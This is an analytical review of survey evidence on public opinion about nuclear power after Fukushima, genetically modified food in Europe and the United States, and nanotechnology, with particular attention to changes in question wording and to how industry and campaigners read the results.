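Siegrist and Visschers (2013), in *Acceptance of nuclear power*, surveyed people in German-speaking Switzerland by post in autumn 2010, in March 2011 just after the Fukushima accident, and in October 2011. Among the 463 people who answered all three surveys, average acceptance of nuclear power fell moderately. Individual answers correlated strongly from one survey to the next, so the strongest supporters before the accident were generally still the strongest afterwards. Earlier attitudes also strongly influenced how people judged plans for a future with more or less nuclear electricity.

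In a companion article, Visschers and Siegrist found that trust strongly affected how people judged the risks and benefits of nuclear power, and that these judgements in turn affected acceptance (summarised in Kristiansen, Bonfadelli and Kovic, 2016, *Risk Perception of Nuclear Energy After Fukushima*). The Fukushima accident lowered acceptance without changing those links. However, people who return three postal questionnaires may care more about energy, and hold firmer views, than the average Swiss resident.

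*Why have some people changed their attitudes toward nuclear power* (Siegrist, Sütterlin and Keller, 2014) reports on a second Swiss panel, 561 people interviewed by telephone about 15 months before the accident and 20 months after it. They saw somewhat more risk after the accident, but this did not explain why supporters became opponents. Those people changed sides mainly because they now saw less benefit. This resembles the earlier finding that Europeans who saw no use for GM food rejected it whatever they thought of its risks. The Swiss result may partly reflect the long gap between the interviews, during which the Swiss government decided to phase out nuclear power and the country debated how to replace it.

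Swiss opinion recovered very little in the next three years. Kristiansen and colleagues surveyed separate samples in 2012, 2013 and 2014, using a scale from 1 (in favour) to 4 (against). The averages were 2.9, 2.9 and 2.8. In a yearly Swiss survey of worries, fear of radioactive contamination also rose, from 5.1 on a ten-point scale in 2010 to 5.7 in 2011, after staying between 4.9 and 5.3 for seven years.

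British opinion hardly changed after the Fukushima accident. Poortinga, Aoyagi and Pidgeon (2013), in *Public perceptions of climate change and energy futures*, compared British surveys from 2005, 2010 and August 2011. The share who wanted to build more nuclear stations or replace the old ones was 43%, 46% and 44%. The share who thought the risks outweighed the benefits fell from 36% in 2010 to 28% in 2011. The 2011 survey was online, while the earlier ones were face to face, and the share who gave no opinion doubled from 7% to 14%. The change of method could account for some of the fall in concern, but it is unlikely to have hidden a large loss of support. The 2011 survey took place five months after the accident, so it would have missed a brief scare. Poortinga (2014) concluded that any effect in Britain had disappeared within months.

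### Japan from 2011 to 2026

People in Japan had less confidence in nuclear power than people in Britain even before Fukushima. An accident at a uranium plant in Tokai-mura had killed two workers, a steam explosion at the Mihama plant had killed four, and an earthquake in 2007 had caused a leak at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa. In Poortinga and colleagues' surveys, the share of Japanese people who thought the rules were sufficient to control nuclear power fell from 19% in 2007 to 9% in July 2011, and the share who would support new stations if they were safer fell from 41% to 30%.

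Other figures from 2011 suggest a bigger drop in support. Asia-Pacific Journal's *74% of Japanese Favor Nuclear Phase-out* (2012) cites a June poll by the newspaper *Asahi Shimbun* in which nearly three-quarters of voters wanted an immediate or gradual phase-out. It also cites Gallup figures showing that support was 62% before the earthquake and had dropped by April. The 62% probably comes from Gallup's worldwide survey of spring 2011, which asked people after the accident what they had thought before it. Bauer, Gylstorff and colleagues (2018), in *The Fukushima accident and public perceptions about nuclear power around the globe*, compared such recollections with polls taken before the accident and found that people overstate how much their views have changed.

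In its yearly survey, *Asahi* asks whether Japan should restart the reactors it shut down after the accident, and the answers are the best guide to what happened next. The table shows them alongside other polls.

| Date | Pollster | Question | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–2021 | Asahi | Restart reactors | about 30% | 50–60% |
| 2022 | Asahi | Restart reactors | 38% | |
| March 2022 | Nikkei | Restart if safety can be ensured | 53% | |
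| July 2022 | Jiji | Restart reactors | 48% | 28% |
| August 2022 | Asahi | Build new reactors | 34% | 58% |
| February 2023 | Asahi | Restart reactors | 51% | 42% |
| December 2025 | Jiji | Restart reactors | 45% | 26% |
| February 2026 | Asahi | Restart reactors | 51% | 35% |

Support in the *Asahi* polls stayed near 30% for nine years, until 2021, then rose by about 20 points in two years. If people had simply been forgetting the accident, support should have risen gradually. World Nuclear News' *Poll finds record support for Japanese reactor restarts* links the rise to higher energy costs after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The *Nikkei* poll reported in Free Malaysia Today's *Most Japanese back nuclear power for first time since Fukushima* (2022) came as Tokyo faced warnings of electricity shortages. By then Japan had been without most of its reactors for a decade, so their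 absence alone had not been enough to change people's minds.

According to NAMPA's *Over Half of Japanese Support Restarting Nuclear Power Plants* (2026), support in the *Asahi* series was 51% in February 2026, the same as three years earlier, but opposition had fallen by 7 points and 14% were undecided. Jiji Press' *Over 40 Pct Back Restart of Nuclear Plants* (2025) reports slightly lower support than in 2022, with 29% undecided in 2025. Among people who took a side, 63% favoured restarts in both Jiji polls, while the share in the *Asahi* polls rose from 55% in 2023 to 59% in 2026. The two pollsters differ on the level of support and slightly on its direction, but neither found a return to the opposition of the 2010s.

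As in the United States, new reactors are less popular than existing ones. In the August 2022 *Asahi* poll, taken days after Prime Minister Fumio Kishida raised the idea of building reactors, 66% of women and 50% of men opposed the idea (Jeong, *Japanese Government's 'Consideration of New and Expanded Nuclear Power Plants'*).

Government policy moved in the same direction as opinion. Adnkronos' *2026 POLLS* (2026) describes a February 2025 energy plan that aims to use as much nuclear power as possible, partly because the government expects artificial intelligence to need a lot of electricity. Restarts have still been slow. Asia Economy counted 14 reactors in commercial operation around the end of 2025, out of 54 before the accident. Tokyo Electric Power Company, which ran the Fukushima plant, expected to restart a reactor at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa in January 2026, its first restart since the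 accident.

### Germany after the phase-out

Germany switched off its last reactors in April 2023. In a March 2025 poll, 55% of Germans wanted to return to nuclear power (Shelton, 2025, *German poll*). The poll, for the price-comparison website Verivox, covered 1,007 people, of whom 36% rejected any renewed use of nuclear power and 9% were undecided (Statista, 2025, *Befürworten Sie den Wiedereinstieg von Deutschland in die Atomkraft?*).

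In March 2011, by contrast, 71% of Germans polled wanted a complete phase-out. Different pollsters asked different questions, so subtracting one figure from the other would be misleading, but wording alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap. Two polls fourteen years apart also don't show when Germans changed their minds.

People who want nuclear power back may still prefer other energy sources. In a 2024 survey by the polling institute forsa for the German environmental foundation DBU, most people said the country should use much more solar, wind and hydropower to avoid shortages and reduce imports (*Mehrheit der Deutschen setzt auf Sonne, Wind und Wasserkraft*, 2024).

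The change in opinion has had little effect on policy so far. In a May 2026 committee session of Germany's parliament, the far-right AfD complained that the government would not change its position, even though plant operators thought a restart was possible (Deutscher Bundestag, 2026). The governing conservatives, the CDU/CSU, said a quick return to nuclear power was impossible because the old plants had already been dismantled too far (Deutscher Bundestag, 2026).

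### The European average

When Eurobarometer surveys asked whether technologies would improve our way of life, 32% of Europeans were optimistic about nuclear energy in 2005 and 39% in 2010. In the 2024 survey, 56% expected it to have a positive effect. The 7-point rise before Fukushima is more reliable than the later one because the question kept its basic form, although the EU had grown from 25 to 27 members.

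The 17-point rise after 2010 is less certain because the 2024 survey worded the question differently. Nanotechnology rose 35 points between the same two surveys, which suggests that the new wording produces higher figures for any technology. EU membership had also changed again, with Croatia joining and the United Kingdom leaving. The surveys were taken one year before Fukushima and thirteen years after it, so they can't show how far European opinion fell in 2011 or when it recovered.

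### Why recovery times differ

British opinion of nuclear power recovered within months of the Fukushima accident, while Swiss opinion had barely begun to recover after three years. In Japan, the *Asahi* polls first showed a majority for restarting reactors twelve years after the accident. In Germany, the added worry about the environment was gone by 2012. A majority of Germans supported the nuclear phase-out in 2011, but by 2025 that majority was gone.

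Countries where acceptance of nuclear power fell more after Chernobyl also tended to see larger falls after Fukushima. Bauer and colleagues assembled polls from 1977 to 2016 and measured acceptance as the share in favour among people who took a side. In the median country, acceptance fell by 11 percentage points after Three Mile Island, 33 after Chernobyl and 17 after Fukushima. Across the eleven countries with data on both Chernobyl and Fukushima, the two falls had a correlation of 0.84. Bauer and colleagues argue that each society interprets a distant accident through its existing view of nuclear power, which the memory of earlier accidents has shaped.

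With only eleven countries, the true correlation could plausibly lie between about 0.5 and 0.96. The database also mixes questions on nuclear energy in general with questions on new plants, and keeps only the poll most favourable to nuclear power in each year, so some of the measured shifts may come from changes in the question asked. Still, it would be surprising if such chance polling effects influenced the same countries 25 years apart.

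Distance from Japan is a less reliable explanation. An earlier study by Kim and colleagues, based on Gallup's worldwide survey, found that opinion worsened more in countries farther from Fukushima. Latré and colleagues, in *Public opinion change after the Fukushima nuclear accident*, studied 41 countries and found that opinion worsened more in those closer to Fukushima and in those building new reactors. Bauer and colleagues, using polls from before and after the accident instead of people's recollections, found no clear effect of distance when they excluded Japan.

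People's judgement of whether a similar accident could happen in their own country probably matters more. Days after the accident, 70% of Germans thought a similar catastrophe could happen in Germany. Poortinga and colleagues suggest that many Britons may have thought the causes of the accident were unlikely to occur in Britain, though they had no data to test this. In Japan the danger was obviously domestic, and two independent inquiries blamed people as well as the tsunami. Writing in 2013, Poortinga and colleagues expected the Japanese to go on rejecting nuclear power for some time, because lost trust is hard to regain. In the *Asahi* series, this held for eight more years, until energy prices rose.

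## Genetically modified food

Genetically modified (GM) food comes from plants or micro-organisms whose genes scientists have altered, for example to make a crop resist disease or grow faster. GM food has had no equivalent of a nuclear accident, which researchers can date to the day, so it is harder to say what changed public opinion and when.

The longest record comes from the European Commission, which surveyed attitudes to biotechnology seven times between 1991 and 2010, starting five years before the first large shipments of American GM soya reached Europe. The two most relevant trend questions are the one that gives the index of optimism for biotechnology as a whole and the one that asks whether GM food should be encouraged, which has figures from 1996 onward. The support figures in the next two tables leave out people who answered "don't know".

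| Country | Index 1991 | Index 1999 | Index 2010 | GM food support 1996 | GM food support 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 82 | 61 | 74 | 66% | 35% |
| Britain | 53 | 5 | 50 | 52% | 44% |
| France | 56 | 25 | 46 | 43% | 16% |
| Finland | | 13 | 59 | 65% | 30% |
| Greece | 70 | −33 | 35 | 49% | 10% |
| Germany | 42 | 23 | 12 | 47% | 22% |
| Austria | | 2 | −7 | 22% | 23% |

### Optimism fell and came back

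Optimism about biotechnology fell sharply in much of Europe during the 1990s. Of the fourteen older EU countries with data for 1999, eleven recorded their lowest optimism score that year (Portugal had scored equally low in 1991). The fall was steepest in Greece, which was the second most optimistic country in 1991 but had far more pessimists than optimists by 1999.

Part of the fall in optimism came before the late-1990s events usually blamed for it. Those events include the arrival of GM soya and the crisis over BSE ("mad cow disease"), a fatal cattle disease that British ministers admitted in March 1996 had probably spread to people. Between 1991 and 1993 the index dropped by 25 points in Germany, 23 in Greece, 18 in the Netherlands and 14 in Ireland. Not every country reached its lowest score in 1999. The Dutch were slightly more optimistic that year than in 1991, and Germany's lowest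 score is from 2010.

In Britain the timing fits the usual account better. The index fell from 47 in 1993 to 26 in 1996 and 5 in 1999. In the late 1990s Arpad Pusztai, a researcher at the Rowett Institute in Scotland, reported that GM potatoes had harmed rats. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, reviewed the work and judged it flawed, but his claim was already public. According to *GMO lobbyists think EU concerns about GMOs have gone away*, an article by the anti-GM campaign group GMWatch, British supermarkets led by Iceland Foods then banned GM ingredients from their own-brand products, and the movement spread to the rest of Europe. Because the surveys were three years apart, they cannot separate the effect of Pusztai's claim from that of BSE, the soya or newspaper coverage.

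Gaskell, Allum and colleagues (2003), in *Climate change for biotechnology*, found that optimism rose in Britain after 1999 and opposition to biotechnology in farming and food fell. They argued that the British public was still open to persuasion. The next survey supported this for biotechnology in general, as the optimism index rose from 17 in 2002 to 50 in 2005, but not for GM food. British support for GM food was 52%, 37%, 46%, 35% and 44% in the five surveys from 1996 to 2010, which looks more like unsettled opinion than persuasion.

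### Support for GM food kept falling

Britain was unusual, because in most of the older EU countries support for GM food was far lower in 2010 than in 1996. Support fell by only a point in Denmark and rose by a point in Austria, where it had been lowest in 1996. The two measures diverged most clearly in Finland, where the index more than doubled, from 24 in 1996 to 59 in 2010, while support for GM food fell by more than half.

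The two measures did not diverge immediately. The next table averages both measures across the fourteen countries that have figures for each in every survey since 1996, counting each country equally.

| Average of 14 countries | 1996 | 1999 | 2002 | 2005 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index of optimism | 34 | 20 | 34 | 48 | 40 |
| Support for GM food | 51% | 40% | 42% | 32% | 28% |

The index and support for GM food both fell until 1999. By 2002 the index was back where it had started, while support had barely moved. Between 2002 and 2005 the index rose 14 points and support fell 10, so the two diverged most sharply well after the scares of the 1990s. Over those three years support fell from 52% to 27% in the Netherlands, from 40% to 22% in Germany and from 56% to 38% in Finland, though it rose in Italy. In 2004 the EU introduced stricter labelling rules for GM food and ended an unofficial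 freeze on new approvals, which may have renewed public attention to GM food. This explanation is a guess based on the timing and was not tested in the surveys.

The percentages also leave out people with no view. In 2010 Ireland's 37% support was among the highest in the EU, but 42% of Irish respondents answered "don't know". Of everyone interviewed there, 21% wanted GM food encouraged and 37% did not.

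### Why the two measures parted

The simplest reason is that the questions are about different things. Someone asked about "biotechnology" may think first of medicine. According to an extract from the 2005 report, published by Times Higher Education as *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2005*, people saw gene therapy, which treats inherited disease by altering a patient's genes, as a risk to society but also as useful and morally acceptable, and they were willing to tolerate the risk. They saw GM food as risky, not useful and morally unacceptable. *More Europeans back biotech*, Pincock's news report on the same survey, described a surge of enthusiasm for medical and industrial biotechnology alongside continued distrust of GM food.

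This explains how an optimist about biotechnology could reject GM food, but not why so many did. The European Commission's 2010 survey explored that question further. Interviewers read out nine statements about GM food, and the researchers combined the answers into four scores: how beneficial people thought it was, how safe, how unfairly its benefits and risks were shared, and how worrying or unnatural it was. They then used regression to estimate how well each score predicted support when the others were held constant.

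Perceived safety was by far the best predictor of support for GM food. Perceived benefit, worry and perceived unfairness each improved the prediction, but much less. Only 22% of Europeans agreed that GM food was safe for their own and their family's health, and 59% disagreed.

That seems to conflict with the 1999 data, in which seeing no benefit reduced support more than seeing a risk did. Part of the difference may come from how the researchers built the 2010 scores. The safety score combines three statements, about health, future generations and the environment. The benefit score combines two, one about the national economy and the other "GM food is not good for you and your family", which people could easily take to be about health. A score built from more and clearer questions usually predicts better, so the 2010 result does not show that benefits had stopped mattering.

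More respondents agreed than disagreed, by 43% to 38%, that GM food helps people in developing countries, but respondents did not see a benefit for themselves.

Seven in ten Europeans also agreed that GM food is fundamentally unnatural, and 60% said it made them uneasy. Views of cloning animals for food were even more negative, with 76% calling it unnatural and only 18% of those with an opinion in favour. The researchers saw these views as part of a wider preference for the natural, which they also saw in the enthusiasm for organic and local food.

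Most people with a science degree, or from a family of scientists, would not encourage GM food, though they were more willing to than other people. People who had discussed GM food or looked it up were no less worried about it than people who had never heard of it.

### The two apples

The best evidence on naturalness is a comparison of two imaginary apples in the 2010 survey. Growers spray apples many times a year against diseases such as scab and mildew. Interviewers described two new ways to control these diseases with limited use of pesticides. The first, called transgenic, puts a resistance gene from another species, "such as a bacterium or animal", into the apple tree. The second, called cisgenic, uses a gene that wild crab apples already have.

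Among people with an opinion, 33% wanted the first method encouraged and 55% the second, which used a crab-apple gene. Among everyone interviewed, the shares were about 29% and 46%. The second method had more support in all 32 countries surveyed, and majority support among those with an opinion in 24. Both methods offered the same cut in pesticide use, so the gap must come largely from the source of the gene.

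Interviewers described the foreign gene first, which may have made the crab-apple gene seem more acceptable, since mentioning an animal gene in an apple is likely to put people off. They used the same wording for both methods when asking whether each should be encouraged, but not when asking about safety and usefulness, so the gaps on those two points are less reliable.

The transgenic apple also helps to show how benefits affect support, because scientists would make it in the same way as other GM food. People thought it just as unnatural (78%, against 76% for GM food), but 55% thought it harmless to the environment, against 30% for GM food, and support was 6 points higher. The promise of less pesticide probably explains this. (One sentence in the European Commission's report gives the difference in support as 10 points, because it uses 37%, the share who thought the apple safe to eat, as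 the figure for support.) A recognisable benefit therefore raised support a little, and taking the gene from a close relative raised it much more.

### Trust after BSE

Shoppers cannot see whether food is genetically modified or beef is infected, so they depend on regulators to tell them whether it is safe. British officials had said for years that beef was safe. After 1996 the public put much less trust in similar assurances about GM soya. The 2010 report describes a crisis of confidence in technology and regulation in the 1990s and traces it to BSE, contaminated blood and other failures.

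If distrust kept GM food unpopular, support should have recovered when trust did. Surveys from 1999 on asked whether various groups were doing a good job for society. The researchers defined a group's "trust surplus" as the share of people with a view who said "good job" minus the share who said "not a good job".

| Trust surplus | 1999 | 2002 | 2005 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry developing biotechnology products | −12 | 20 | 41 | 50 |
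| Own government, regulating biotechnology | 22 | 27 | 33 | 46 |
| EU, making laws on biotechnology | | 48 | 42 | 56 |
| University scientists | | 73 | 78 | 80 |

Between 1999 and 2010, the surplus for industry in France rose from −35 to 52, while support for GM food fell from 28% to 16%. Sweden had the largest recovery of any country, from −46 to 70, but support there still fell from 33% to 28%. BSE may well help explain the loss of support up to 1999, but it poorly explains the declines after that.

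The trust explanation may still hold if trust recovered for biotechnology in general but not for food. Eurobarometer's *Food-related risks* (2010), a separate survey for the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), offers a little evidence for this. It found that fear of BSE had faded, with the share of people "very worried" about it falling from 22% in 2005 to 17%. While 58% thought the authorities were doing enough about animal diseases of that kind, only 42% thought so about new technologies, though the examples interviewers gave were cloning and nanotechnology, not GM food. Europeans also split almost evenly, 46% to 42%, on whether the authorities put consumers' health before producers' profits.

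Once people had decided that GM food was unsafe, better regulators may have given them little reason to reconsider, because shops sold hardly any of it and nobody offered them a GM product they wanted.

### A slip in the 2010 report

The European Commission's 2010 report gives inconsistent figures for European support for GM food. A bar chart shows 23% agreeing that it should be encouraged (5% totally agreeing and 18% tending to agree) and 61% against. The text gives 27% in support and 57% unwilling to support it.

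The chart is right. The report's annex, which lists the answers by country, has 22.8% for and 61.0% against. The text seems to have used the chart's 2005 bar by mistake, which adds up to 27% for and 57% against. This is consistent with the 58% against that SeedQuest, a seed-industry news site, gave when the 2005 results came out. The mistake is easy to miss because 27% is also correct for 2010 if "don't knows" are left out, but the share against would then be 73%.

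Support fell by 4 points from its 2005 level and the share who totally disagreed rose from 28% to 33%, although the text also concludes that opinion had not changed substantially. Bulgaria and Romania, where only about 11% of people were in favour, joined the EU between the two surveys, but they are too small to account for more than one point of the fall in support.

Industry and campaigners interpreted the 2010 Eurobarometer survey on biotechnology very differently. EuropaBio, the European biotechnology industry association, announced that 80% of Europeans favoured biotechnology or did not oppose it (Technology Networks, *Eurobarometer on Biotechnology 2010*, 2010). That figure matches the sum of three groups in the survey's general question on biotechnology: the 53% who were optimistic, the 7% who expected no effect and the 20% who did not know. EuropaBio also said that confidence and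 optimism were rising, though the optimism index had fallen since 2005 in most countries. The same statement put European approval of farm biotechnology at around 40%, well above any of the survey's averages for GM food (Bionity, *EuropaBio Responds to the Eurobarometer on Biotechnology 2010*).

The campaigners' figures were more accurate. GMWatch's *Eurobarometer* reports that 70% thought GM food unnatural and 59% thought it unsafe for their families, and both figures match the annex. It also quotes a campaigner, Marco Contiero, who argued that because 84% had heard of GM food, the opposition rested on knowledge. But the 84% figure doesn't show how much people knew about it.

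### Did worry collapse after 2010?

In 2010, 66% of Europeans were worried about GM ingredients in their food. The figure was 27% in 2019 and 25% in 2025. If these figures were comparable, this would be one of the largest recorded falls in perceived risk for any technology.

The 2010 survey and the newer ones measure different things. In 2010, interviewers asked people how worried they were about each of 17 food problems, from "very" to "not at all". The 66% combines those who were "very" and "fairly" worried, and people could be worried about all 17. In the newer surveys, people are shown 15 topics and asked which they have heard of, then which of these concern them most. Someone who is fairly worried about GM food but more worried about pesticides, antibiotics and additives would count as worried in 2010 but might not in 2019.

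If the new question lowered the figures, it should have lowered them for other topics too, and it did.

| Share worried or concerned | 2010 | 2019 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pesticide residues in food | about 70% | 39% | 39% |
| Antibiotic, hormone or steroid residues in meat | about 70% | 44% | 36% |
| GM ingredients in food or drink | 66% | 27% | 25% |

Nobody has suggested that Europeans suddenly stopped worrying about pesticides, so most of the drop in reported concern about GM food is probably due to the new question.

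Some of the decline in concern about GM food may still be real. By 2019, concern had fallen to a little over half of its 2010 level for pesticides and a little over 60% for antibiotics. If concern about GM food had fallen in the same proportion, it would have been about 37% to 41% in 2019 instead of 27%. GM food also fell from fourth to eighth among the concerns, but even this ranking is only a rough guide because the lists differed, with microplastics appearing for the first time in 2019.

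When surveys used the older question, which asked people to rate each problem in turn, worry rose slightly, from 63% in 2005 to 66% in 2010. It "collapsed" only when the question changed. ISAAA's *Europeans Now Less Skeptic About GMOs* (2020), a newsletter item from an organisation that promotes GM crops, summarises an article by Mihael Cristin Ichim that compares the 2005 figure with 27% in 2019 and skips 2010. ISAAA also reports that concern about GM organisms in the environment fell from 30% in 2005 to 19% in 2011. Support for GM food fell over almost the same years, so less concern did not mean more approval.

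Both sides nevertheless accepted that concern had fallen, but they disagreed about why. EFSA's *Europeans on today's food issues* (2019) reported that Europeans seemed less concerned than before about issues such as GM organisms. An industry website, gminfo.eu, ran the headline "Most Europeans hardly care about GMOs" and pointed out that concern had more than halved. GMWatch replied that people had stopped worrying because they rightly assumed that manufacturers kept GM ingredients out of their food. Almost all GM crops in the EU go into animal feed, and the resulting meat, milk and eggs carry no GM label. On this view, the fall in concern does not show that people have come to accept GM food.

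GMWatch has the stronger argument, although the fall was smaller than either side thought. The newer question measures salience, or how much an issue is on people's minds, and a person can oppose something without thinking about it much. In Finland, for example, 64% of people opposed encouraging GM food in 2010, yet only 13% named it as a concern in 2019, almost the lowest share in the EU. The EU-wide question on support has no results after 2010, so this series can't show whether approval has risen since. EFSA's *2025 Eurobarometer on Food Safety in the EU* is more careful than the 2019 announcement and compares its results only with those of 2022.

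### Gene editing

Genome editing changes a plant's or animal's own DNA at a chosen point, often without adding a gene from another species. The apple comparison suggests that people might accept it more readily than older kinds of genetic modification, because they minded foreign genes most.

Few Europeans have an opinion on genome editing so far. In the 2019 survey, 22% had heard of it and 4% named it as a concern, the lowest figures among the 15 topics. In Eurobarometer's *Food safety in the EU* (2025), 37% had heard of it and 9% were concerned, and only nanotechnology in food worried fewer people. If respondents could choose only topics they had heard of, about 18% of those who had heard of genome editing were concerned about it in 2019 and 24% in 2025.

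The 9% does not mean that the other 91% approve, because most of them had never heard of the subject. The rise from 4% is also uncertain, because the 2025 list described the topic more broadly, as new biotechnology in food production, with genome editing as an example. GMWatch predicts that worry about "hidden GMOs" will grow if gene-edited food goes on sale without labels. The industry hopes people will treat it like the crab-apple gene. The 2010 survey gives that hope some support, but respondents had only a few seconds to react to a description of the apple, and there had been no campaign against it.

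### The United States

Americans have eaten GM ingredients since the mid-1990s, for most of that time without compulsory labels. Their opinion of GM food did not collapse around 1999. Gallup asked several times between 1999 and 2005 whether foods produced with biotechnology were a serious health hazard, and roughly a quarter to a third of respondents said yes each time.

Concern later rose in the United States. Pew Research Center asked Americans whether GM foods are better or worse for people's health than other foods, or neither. The share who said worse rose from 39% in 2016 to 49% in 2018 and 51% in 2019, while the share who saw no difference fell from 48% to 41%. Congress passed a national labelling law in July 2016 after a long public argument, which may have drawn attention to GM ingredients, though Pew's polls cannot show that it did. Pew also found that most of the increase up to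 2018 came from people who knew little about science. In Europe the link with education ran the other way, at least for how many people named GM ingredients as a concern. In the 2019 EU survey, 30% of people who had stayed in education to 20 or beyond did so, against 19% of those who had left by 15.

American polls, like the European ones, are easy to misread. In 2014 Pew found that 57% of Americans thought GM foods generally unsafe to eat and 37% thought them safe, whereas 88% of the scientists it surveyed called them safe. In a 20-country survey in 2019 and 2020, 38% of Americans called them unsafe and 27% safe. The 19-point difference is weak evidence that fear fell, because the later question let people say they did not know enough, and about a third did. Over the same period, concern rose on Pew's trend question about health.

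Everyone in the 20-country survey answered the same question, so the results can be compared fairly between countries. In the typical country, 48% thought GM food unsafe and 13% thought it safe. Americans were less worried, but even after more than twenty years of eating GM food, more of them called it unsafe than safe.

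## Nanotechnology

Nanotechnology means making and controlling materials on a scale of roughly 1 to 100 billionths of a metre, where familiar substances often behave differently. Manufacturers use it in sunscreens, stain-resistant clothing, sports equipment and electronics. In the early 2000s many officials and researchers feared that the public would turn against nanotechnology as Europeans had against GM food.

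### Why officials feared a backlash

Priest and Greenhalgh (2011), in *Nanotechnology as an experiment in democracy*, argue that American scientists and policymakers probably consulted the public early about nanotechnology because objections to GM crops had surprised them. Some supporters of consultation wanted citizens to have a say, and others wanted to protect the technology from public disapproval. Besley (2010), in *Current research on public perceptions of nanotechnology*, writes that many of the social scientists involved had studied nuclear power or farm biotechnology and hoped to help decision makers avoid the mistakes made with those technologies.

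In 2003 the US Congress passed the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act, which provided for public input into policy. The law also aimed to develop the technology quickly, and Fisher and Mahajan argue in *Contradictory intent?* that it never settled the tension between the two aims. The National Science Foundation gave $13 million to a centre at Arizona State University, where researchers tested, among other things, whether citizens could discuss nanotechnology without splitting into hostile groups. The University of South Carolina ran a "citizens' school" where local people met experts.

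Britain had already held a public debate on GM crops, called GM Nation?, in 2002 and 2003. In 2005 the University of Newcastle and Greenpeace organised NanoJury UK. Sixteen members of the public questioned expert witnesses and made 23 recommendations, including one for more dialogue between citizens and scientists (*Nanoethics, Science Communication, and a Fourth Model for Public Engagement*).

Most of the recorded predictions were warnings without a probability or a date. In 2007 David Rejeski, who directed the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, a research programme in Washington, warned that "the slightest bump", even a false alarm about safety, could undermine public confidence (*Poll reveals public awareness of nanotech stuck at low level* (2007)). Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, said that without a major education effort American opinion could divide as it had over nuclear power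 and global warming (Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies).

### Few people noticed

Few Americans heard much about nanotechnology. In polls by Peter D. Hart Research for Rejeski's project, the share who had heard "a lot" about it fell from 10% in 2006 to 6% in 2007. Over the same year, the number of consumer products on the project's list more than doubled, to over 500. In a Harris poll about five years later, the share was 5% (IEEE Spectrum's *Public Awareness of Nanotechnology Continues to Dwindle*). The share who had heard either "a lot" or "some" was 30% in 2006 and 31% in 2009.

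In the 2007 Hart poll, 51% would not say whether benefits or risks were greater, 18% expected more benefits and 6% expected more risks. Interviewers then read respondents a short statement about the benefits and risks. Among people who had heard nothing about nanotechnology, the share expecting more risks rose from 4% to 31%. A year later, after the same procedure, the share of all respondents expecting more risks rose from 6% to 23%, and the share expecting more benefits rose from 20% to 30%. These results seemed to support the warnings, because they suggested that people would worry once they knew more.

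The long-running American General Social Survey provides the best trend data. Interviewers explained that nanotechnology builds materials and machines atom by atom, then asked whether its benefits would outweigh its harmful results. The figures come from the National Science Board's *Public assessment of the benefits and harms of nanotechnology, by respondent characteristic* (2018), except for those in the last two rows, which exclude "don't know" answers.

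| Answer | 2006 | 2008 | 2010 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits greater | 40% | 39% | 37% | 50% |
| About equal | 19% | 13% | 9% | 10% |
| Harms greater | 9% | 9% | 11% | 18% |
| Don't know | 32% | 40% | 43% | 21% |
| Benefits greater, among those with an opinion | 59% | 64% | 65% | 64% |
| Harms greater, among those with an opinion | 13% | 15% | 19% | 23% |

The share of survey respondents who expected nanotechnology to do more harm than good doubled in ten years, and it rose at every level of education. The 7-point increase between 2010 and 2016 is about twice what chance would explain in samples of this size. But optimists outnumbered pessimists by almost three to one in 2016. Most of the change after 2010 came as "don't know" answers halved, and the share of optimists rose about two points for every one-point rise in the share of pessimists. The survey can't show whether people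 had learned more by 2016 or were just more willing to answer.

Expectations differed greatly with knowledge of science. In 2016, among the quarter of respondents who scored highest on a science quiz, 72% expected more benefits than harm and 8% expected more harm than benefits. Among the lowest-scoring quarter, the figures were 29% and 24%.

Europeans were no more alarmed. In the European Commission's 2010 survey, 55% had never heard of nanotechnology. After interviewers described its use in consumer products, about six in ten of those with an opinion supported it, whereas opponents of GM food outnumbered supporters by three to one. Support for nanotechnology was above 70% in Poland, Finland and the Czech Republic and below 50% in Greece and Austria, where GM food was also unpopular. Opponents of nanotechnology, like those of GM food, objected mainly on grounds of safety, followed by a lack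 of benefits. The share of people expecting nanotechnology to make life worse had grown since the previous survey.

Later European surveys show no backlash either. In 2024, 76% of respondents expected nanotechnology to have a positive effect, compared with 67% for biotechnology (European Commission). Even in Austria the figure was 68%.

In the 2025 Eurobarometer food survey, 30% of respondents had heard of nanotechnology in food and 6% named it among their main concerns, the lowest share for any of the 15 topics. Low awareness explains only part of this. Among those who had heard of it, roughly 20% named it as a main concern (6% divided by 30%), compared with about 42% for GM ingredients and 52% for microplastics, which are also too small to see.

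People can express much more worry when asked about particular uses of nanotechnology. In *Perceptions of risk from nanotechnologies and trust in stakeholders*, 85% of the public saw a risk in food made with nanotechnology, compared with 55% of the academics surveyed. Among the public, 72% saw a risk in cosmetics and sunscreens, and 71% in medicines. As with mobile phones, people can see a risk in a product and still want it. But the 85% figure for food is a reason not to read the low level of concern in 2025 as approval.

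### The citizen panel

Priest and her colleagues ran a panel study to see how people form opinions about a technology they hardly know. They recruited 76 people in South Carolina through a business club, a chamber of commerce, churches, an environmental group, a day care centre and a cancer charity. The panel members gave a long interview in summer 2007 and answered further surveys in spring 2008, winter 2008 and autumn 2009.

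*Risk Perceptions Starting to Shift?* (Priest, Greenhalgh and Kramer, 2010) found that the panel's views of risks, benefits and regulation at first resembled those of 177 nanotechnology experts. By the second survey the two groups had begun to differ, mainly over "societal" risks, which include loss of privacy, military use and economic harm. *Opinion on Nanotechnology* (Besley, Kramer and Priest, 2008) had found that experts judged these risks separately from risks to health and the environment.

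A later study, *Factors influencing societal response of nanotechnology*, overstates Priest and Greenhalgh's results by describing them as a rapid rise in public concern about societal risks. Only 34 of the 76 people answered all four surveys. On a five-point scale, their average rating of the five societal risks rose by about 0.3 points between the first two surveys, and their rating of the three physical risks by about 0.2. Average risk ratings then fell, and rose slightly by the end. Priest and Greenhalgh tested 22 ratings of risks, benefits and the need for regulation, and none changed by a statistically significant amount over the whole study.

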